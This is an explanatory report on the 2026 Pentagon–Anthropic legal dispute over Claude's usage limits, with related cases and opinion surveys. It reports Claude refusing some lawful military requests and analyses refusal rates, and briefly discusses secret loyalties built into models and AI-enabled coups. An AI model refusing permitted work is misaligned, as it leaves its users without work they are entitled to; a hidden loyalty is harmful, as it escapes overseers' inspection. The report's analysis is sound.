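An army can use a model's skill at planning or hacking only in ways that its contract with the developer and the model's training allow. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over who sets those terms. The lawsuits revealed emails and memos that would normally have stayed secret, so the dispute is unusually good evidence of what a government and a frontier developer can do to each other.

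### From first use to the ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

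Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping a use that these limits forbade.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked for an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every Pentagon AI contract.

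US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro the same month. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identify this as the operation in which Claude's use became contentious, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

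Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

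Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the armed forces from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Michael did not write the four-page memo explaining the risk until 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

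### The arguments about the two limits

The government worried most that Claude might refuse a lawful request during an operation and get soldiers killed. It had some evidence of refusals. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) mentions refused requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Commanders could not rely on getting an answer during a battle.

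The government also objected in principle to a company deciding which lawful operations its software may support, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over its lawful uses.

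Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do. That argument has some force, because the Defense Intelligence Agency believes it can buy location data without a warrant. Using software to compile such data into detailed records of millions of people's lives might therefore be lawful. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use AI for either purpose Anthropic ruled out. If so, the dispute was about who may decide, and the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But a government that plans for wars it cannot foresee has reason not to give up an option.

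Both sides conflate what a contract permits with what a model is trained to refuse. Suppose Claude refuses 2 in every 1,000 legitimate requests, so a headquarters that makes 5,000 requests a day gets 10 refusals. Signing an all-lawful-uses clause would not change that number, because the refusals come from training. Switching to a model that refuses 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to 5. The government's fear of sudden refusals is therefore a better argument for testing models and buying the most dependable one than for the clause. A developer that insists on contractual limits may also train its models to refuse more, which would give the Pentagon some reason to treat those limits as a warning sign. Comparing how often Claude and its replacements refuse real military requests would show whether the Pentagon was right to do so.

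The memo's more alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The company gave the court evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Lin also noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier technically than any other opaque model.

### Why the courts disagreed

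Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won in California on 27 August and lost 2–1 in the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September. The table draws on Lin's order and, for the appeal, on the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | California court | Washington appeals court |
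|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

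The first difference comes from the wording. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The 2018 Act covers the same sabotage and malicious additions by "any person", as well as extracting data from a system or acting to "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some requests. RedState quotes him as saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", which he considered irrelevant under this Act.

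Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act required the same malicious intent as the older statute, so the Pentagon had used it unlawfully. She interpreted "manipulate" by the words around it. If a library banned anyone who might "steal, burn or otherwise interfere with" its books, few people would apply the rule to a publisher that declined to sell it a book. The majority can answer that Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

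The majority's reading is broad enough to cover every frontier developer, since each trains its models to refuse something and so "manipulates" its product in Katsas's sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk. The statute requires the Pentagon to find that no milder measure would work, but the law firm reports that the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's objection on that point.

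The courts disagreed about retaliation, and the wording of the statutes does not explain why. Lin relied partly on Michael's memo, which said that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The majority found no causal connection between the company's speech and the designation. The chronology gives each side some support. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract clause. But newspapers had already covered the dispute, and the orders of 27 February attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". The contract dispute and the company's speech probably both motivated the designation. In Lin's court the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, and the memo made that hard.

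The judges also differed in how far they trusted the government. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in his favour because national security was at stake. It accepted his claim of urgency, partly because the war with Iran began the day after the orders. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The government had conceded in California that this is also true of Claude's competitors.

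### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That is hard to accept because the April order in the same case described the questions as "novel and difficult" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

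The full court had announced no decision by 4 December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. But three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* that in early December the same court declined to rehear a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations.

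### What the government can threaten

Refusing to buy is the government's weakest threat. Anthropic's contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company estimated that it would have lost "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 if Lin had let all the measures stand. Even $2 billion would be about 20 times the contract's maximum annual value.

The difference comes from other customers. The table shows a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual sales. The Pentagon directly buys $0.1 billion of this, contractors buy $1 billion for their military work, and the same contractors and other military suppliers buy $8 billion for their civilian business.

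| Government action | Sales at risk | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the contract | $0.1 billion | 0.5% |
| Also bar the model from contractors' military work | $1.1 billion | 5.5% |
| Also bar military suppliers from any business with the developer | $9.1 billion | 45.5% |

Hegseth's order of 27 February was of the third kind. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it, and Lin struck it down. The designation the appeals court upheld is of the second kind. Its exact reach was still unclear in October because, as Steptoe points out, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

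Uncertainty alone can drive away a developer's customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration that had nothing to do with weapons. A contractor that earns $500 million from the Pentagon and spends $1 million on Claude has a strong reason to switch, even if its lawyers think the ban is probably illegal.

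Anthropic survived the designation. It listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and they ended the first day above the offer price, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court had blocked the widest orders since 26 March, so the listing shows that Anthropic could survive the narrower ban, but not that it could have survived Hegseth's original one. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's income might have signed within a week. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described the harm as "a relatively contained risk" to one company (MeriTalk).

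Hegseth proposed using emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits, but the government never did so. The Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a firm's other customers. Forcing a company to deliver an existing model is easier than forcing its engineers to train a new one well. Lin thought the threat undermined the designation, because the Pentagon had treated Claude as essential days before calling it a danger. Both positions make sense if the Pentagon badly wanted Claude but disliked depending on Anthropic. They are much harder to reconcile with the memo's claim that Anthropic was a "hostile party".

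A government can also threaten a developer with export controls, which restrict which foreign customers may use its technology. They would matter most to a developer with many customers abroad. They can also hurt the government that imposes them, because foreign buyers may turn to its rivals' models.

The government may come to use its supply-chain powers routinely. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, and agencies had seldom used the 2018 Act. By December the government had also restricted the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which lawyers took as a further sign that these powers were becoming an important tool (Howard and Lerman, 2026, *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*).

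### What a developer can withhold

A developer has leverage if its model does something no other model can and replacing it is slow. Anthropic had some of both. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Claude, and officials later expected to move the last classified work off it by October. In the meantime, US forces used Claude in the war with Iran.

The scarce capability was in software security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would share its Mythos model for defensive cyber work. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it that month, a few weeks after the designation. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and repairing flaws. So the government needed at least one Anthropic product while it was trying to exclude the company.

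That kind of technical lead does not last. Mythos was the first model to complete the British government's simulated attack on a company network, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did it too. If a rival catches up in two months and moving to a new supplier takes six, the time needed to switch protects the developer for longer than its technical lead does.

By November the Pentagon had largely moved on from Claude. Michael told CNBC that it was not using the model for "war activities", and complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. RedState's account contradicts him on weapons development, which it says the company permitted. He may have been describing the standard commercial terms, or exaggerating.

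### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the orders against Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his judgement needs independent support.

The contract limits OpenAI described in principles published on 8 July cover much the same two uses as Anthropic's, according to Broadband Breakfast, and also rule out high-stakes automated decisions. Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, yet he did not designate OpenAI.

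One possible explanation is that the contract forbids only what the law or the Pentagon's own rules already forbid, which would satisfy Hegseth and be consistent with OpenAI's public statement. The Pentagon could then loosen the limits by changing its rules. Another is that the Pentagon accepted real limits from a supplier that did not criticise it in public, which would support Lin's finding that it punished Anthropic for speaking out. The full contract would show which explanation is right. OpenAI also says that companies should inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

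### Google and SpaceX

Project Maven shows how the balance of power between the state and a supplier depends on what the supplier controls. After employees protested in 2018, Google let its contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other firms took over the work, and Maven kept growing. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and was supplying the Pentagon again by 2026.

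Ukraine's reliance on SpaceX gave the company power over military operations. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, for communications and for controlling drones. That September Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the coast of Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Elon Musk, who runs the company, refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Early reports that he had switched off working coverage were wrong, as his biographer Walter Isaacson acknowledged. The Pentagon has since contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, which gives a government more say over the service than it would have if the service were donated.

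| Case | Could the supplier stop a particular use? | Could the customer replace it quickly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | No, it could only leave | Yes | The programme continued |
| SpaceX and Ukraine, 2022 | Yes, from its own network | No | Ukraine could not use Starlink for the attack |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Only through the contract and the model's training | Within months | The Pentagon moved to other suppliers |

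Running the service gives a supplier more power than writing the terms of use. SpaceX could decide where Starlink worked during an operation, while Anthropic handed over a finished model and could not see how the Pentagon used it. The fear that a company might switch off its product during a war therefore applies much more to Starlink than to Claude Gov. It would also apply to a model that runs on the developer's own computers and that soldiers use over the internet, so an army that wants independence should consider where a model runs as well as what its contract permits.

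Who sets the terms also depends on the customer's power over the developer. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with blacklisting and emergency production orders, but Ukraine could not do this to SpaceX. A small state that buys an American model would be in Ukraine's position, and would depend on the American government as well as the company.

These cases show how pressure can work, such as a ban that works by frightening a supplier's other customers, but not how often developers give in, because disputes become public mainly when somebody refuses. If ten developers received the same demand, nine accepted it privately and one went to court, newspapers would cover only the one that resisted, and a reader might conclude that developers usually resist. Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Finding out what each gave up, if anything, would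 do more to show how often developers give in than studying another well-known dispute.

### A state-run frontier project

A government could avoid these disputes by training a frontier model itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. A state-run project would let officials decide what the model refuses, keep its design secret and continue using it even if companies objected.

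The first obstacle to a state project is staffing, since most people who can train a frontier model work for private developers. The government could hire them, or take over a company and keep its staff, but some would leave, and engineers can move more easily than a factory can. The project would also lose the civilian customers whose payments now finance better models, so taxpayers would have to cover the whole cost every year to keep up.

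State control would also concentrate power. A developer that refuses an order is one of the few outsiders able to stop a government from misusing AI, even if nobody elected it. Forethought's proposals against AI-enabled coups rely on several suppliers building military AI. If a president controlled the only frontier model and could dismiss the people who trained it, a secret loyalty would be easier to build into the model and harder for anyone else to detect. A private developer could build one in too, so outside inspection matters whether the state or a company is in control.

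Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a motive to sabotage any project that might dominate them, and a national programme would be an obvious target. But a government could protect one site better than several companies can protect many, and it could bargain with rivals over a project it controlled.

The Pentagon could get much of the independence of a state-run project by using models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It can run such a model on its own computers and retrain it to refuse less, and no supplier can withdraw its copy. If the best open model is behind the best closed one, it would have to accept a less capable model. That may hardly matter for translating documents, but in a cyber operation, a model a year behind might miss a flaw that the enemy's model finds.

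Congress could instead write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. That would answer the government's objection to executives setting policy, and developers that insist on such limits would no longer lose business to competitors that don't. A contract clause allowing all lawful uses would then include the limits automatically. The law would be difficult to draft. In the targeting process that Maven's users follow, software can discard most possible targets before a person approves a strike, so a law requiring human selection would have to specify how much of that process a person must do. Enforcing the law would be even harder, because much of the evidence would be secret and Congress would need inspectors with access to it.

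## Surveys of AI researchers, military officers and the public

AI researchers, military officers and the public can also limit military AI. Leading AI specialists are scarce and can easily find other work, officers can leave a tool switched off, and voters can elect politicians who would restrict the technology. Surveys measure what these groups say they would accept, which may differ from what they do.

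### What AI researchers say they would work on

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, conducted in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Each person saw two of three kinds of military or intelligence work and rated their support for other researchers in their country doing each one, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

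| Kind of work | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents who opposed autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took on such work. Of these opponents, 75 percent said they would avoid the project, and 42 percent (31 percent of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to.

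People who feel strongly about a subject may be more likely to answer questions about it. If nobody who ignored the survey would resign or threaten to, the share who would do so would fall from 31 percent to about 5 percent. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so many may never have to decide whether to resign.

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed AI professionals at US companies. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people and got 160 replies, a response rate of 4 percent. They asked whether respondents "generally feel negative, neutral, or positive" about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. About 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and fewer than 25 percent negative.

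The survey also included an experiment in which each person read about one of several invented Pentagon contracts. Among those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent (8 of 19 people) for a project on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. Both groups were very small.

People were also less willing to work on the Pentagon's back-office systems than on disaster relief, so avoiding combat is only part of what they want. They may also want to do visible good, or they may find back-office systems dull.

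Neither survey reliably measures how many AI specialists would refuse military work, but both show that the number depends heavily on what the work is for. CSET later compared its results with those of another survey and found that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects. The two surveys described here predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, either of which could have changed people's minds.

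### The Google letter of April 2026

Letters from employees are a different kind of evidence because the signatories select themselves. On 27 April 2026, Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) counted more than 600 signatures. The signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported about a thousand signatures.

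Google staff warned in the letter that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also argued that Google could not monitor how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

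Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, so a thousand signatures equal about half a percent of the staff. The 2018 letter against Project Maven had more than 3,000 signatures, or nearly 4 percent of the roughly 80,000 people Alphabet employed at the time. The lower share does not prove that opinion inside Google has changed, because employees who did not sign may disagree with the letter, may never have seen it or may fear for their jobs.

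Four days after the letter, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies that had agreed to put AI on its classified networks. Google did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for comment. In 2018, by contrast, it let the Maven contract expire.

Protest may have become harder to organise. An interviewee told Fortune that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. But the protest against Maven may have been an unusual success even in 2018. Some Microsoft employees asked their company that year to drop its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft went ahead with the bid and won the contract in October 2019, as Aiken and colleagues recount.

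### Whether engineers can stop a programme

Far fewer people have resigned over military work than the 31 percent in Zhang and colleagues' survey might suggest. Aiken and colleagues report that "several" Google employees resigned over Maven. The comparison is imperfect because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and because Google gave in, which removed the reason for others to leave.

Quiet refusal is probably more common than open protest. In the headset scenarios, the most popular response was to avoid working on the project. Across all the scenarios, people were least likely to consider resigning, joining a public protest or speaking out publicly.

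Researchers who avoid working on a military project do little to stop it if it needs only a few people. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that about 74 percent of respondents opposed work on autonomous weapons. If a developer has 100 leading specialists with the same views and needs 10 for a weapons project, it can still choose from the 26 who are not opposed. But if 31 of the 100 resign, it loses almost a third of the people who build its civilian models, which earn far more than any Pentagon contract.

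The threat of resignation is therefore strongest at frontier developers and weaker at defence firms, whose staff knew what the company made when they joined. Engineers who refuse the work are more likely to shift it to another company than to prevent it, as happened when other firms took over Maven. They could prevent it, at least for a while, if just one developer had the necessary model.

### What makes officers trust AI

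*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The armed forces will choose their future generals and admirals from this group. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He calls them a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

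Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision and how many civilians died. The officers then rated their trust from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"), and he converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Officers' average trust in AI was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more with international regulation than without it.

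Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Going from the fewest deaths to the most lowered it by 0.31, almost three times the effect of precision. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An earlier study by Lushenko and Sparrow likewise found that officers did not want to hand decisions over entirely to machines.

The scenarios specified how many civilians would die, which officers cannot know when deciding whether to use a weapon. They also described a technology used by troops in the field, whereas Lushenko draws conclusions about advice on strategy. He argues that senior officers apply much the same standards to both, but the scenarios didn't test that.

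Some behaviour fits the survey's findings, such as soldiers switching off Maven's algorithms when accuracy dropped. But the growth in Maven's user numbers is weak evidence of trust, because officers may have to use a system they distrust. If they have little time for each decision, they may still follow its recommendations.

### Opinion in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey of the public. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

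The uses ranged from analysing satellite images for enemy supply routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". That system got the lowest rating in every country, but only Britain's average, 3.89, was below the midpoint of 4. People might have rated it lower if the question had described a weapon for attack.

General opinions about AI predicted the answers best. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average, while those who were one point more supportive of using military force rated them only 0.17 points higher. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were no less favourable to the six uses overall, but were less favourable to the autonomous system.

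This suggests that a government could lose support for military AI because of events in civilian life, such as a wave of job losses. But the survey measured opinions only once, so it cannot show whether changing someone's opinion of chatbots would change their opinion of targeting software.

Support varied mostly among people within the same country, and only about 5 percent of the variation was between countries. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose people have seen military AI in use.

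### American polls during the Anthropic dispute

Several pollsters questioned Americans during the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), commissioned by the think tank ITIF, covered 1,976 adults online on 25 February, two days before President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist from 6 to 9 March. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the Morning Consult poll and about 3 for the Quinnipiac poll, but neither pollster's summary includes a response rate.

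| Subject of the question | Favour fewer limits on the government | Favour more limits | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% | Quinnipiac University |
| Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% | Morning Consult |
| The military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" | 45% | 44% | Quinnipiac University |
| AI-powered mass surveillance | 30% | 54% | Morning Consult |
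| AI companies restricting military use | 29% | 53% | Morning Consult |
| AI companies restricting military use | 25% | 44% | YouGov |

The 62 percent combines 49 percent who would research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 13 percent who oppose even research.

The two questions on surveillance got very different answers, probably because "security purposes" suggests foreign enemies, while "mass surveillance" suggests the government watching everyone. Another 46 percent in the Morning Consult poll would allow AI surveillance only of specific targets and with a warrant.

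The questions in the last two rows are nearly the same, but Republicans answered them differently. In February, 43 percent said companies should be allowed to set limits, compared with 24 percent in March. Morning Consult mentioned bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples, which may have made company limits sound more reasonable. Trump also attacked Anthropic between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him.

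Few people had closely followed the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth. In February, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about it, so many were giving an opinion on something they had just learned of. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, found that nearly half sided with Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, reports that three-quarters of Americans support such limits. Its figure deserves less weight than those of pollsters with no stake in the answer.

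Opposition to AI target selection was strongest among young adults. Quinnipiac University found that people born between 1997 and 2008 opposed it by 69 to 24 percent, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47 to 32 percent. Armies and AI companies recruit mainly from the younger group, so its views could limit military AI through hiring before they limit it through elections.

The most popular limit, which 79 percent supported in the Morning Consult poll, is that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It may be the easiest limit to satisfy formally, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has made that decision. Many of the 79 percent probably imagined a more thorough review.

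### When the question mentions an enemy

People who dislike a weapon may still want it if an enemy has it, so a security dilemma could change opinion as well as policy. Lushenko reports that a 2016 experiment by Horowitz found that international competition can increase public support for autonomous weapons.

The 2026 polls are weaker evidence of this effect than they first appear. Morning Consult found that 71 percent of respondents wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons to defend against enemies who might use them. Another question in the same poll did not mention enemies, and 70 percent chose either research alone or research followed by deployment, so mentioning enemies seems to have added almost no support for research.

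Republicans' answers changed more. On the first question, 35 percent favoured developing and deploying the weapons, while on the second, 48 percent agreed that the country must develop them to stay ahead of its adversaries. The second question offered a ban as the alternative and left out research without deployment, so some people may have changed their answers because their preferred option was missing.

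A greater foreign threat mattered mainly to specialists who already supported military work. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 40 percent of those who felt positive about Pentagon projects said it would make them more willing to take on such a project, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted a technology about equally whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted it. One officer worried that China, if it had the technology, might also have learned how to defeat it.

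In the nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of the six military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may want their own side to have a dangerous technology if rivals are building it. Alternatively, they may simply see AI as powerful, for good and ill. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.
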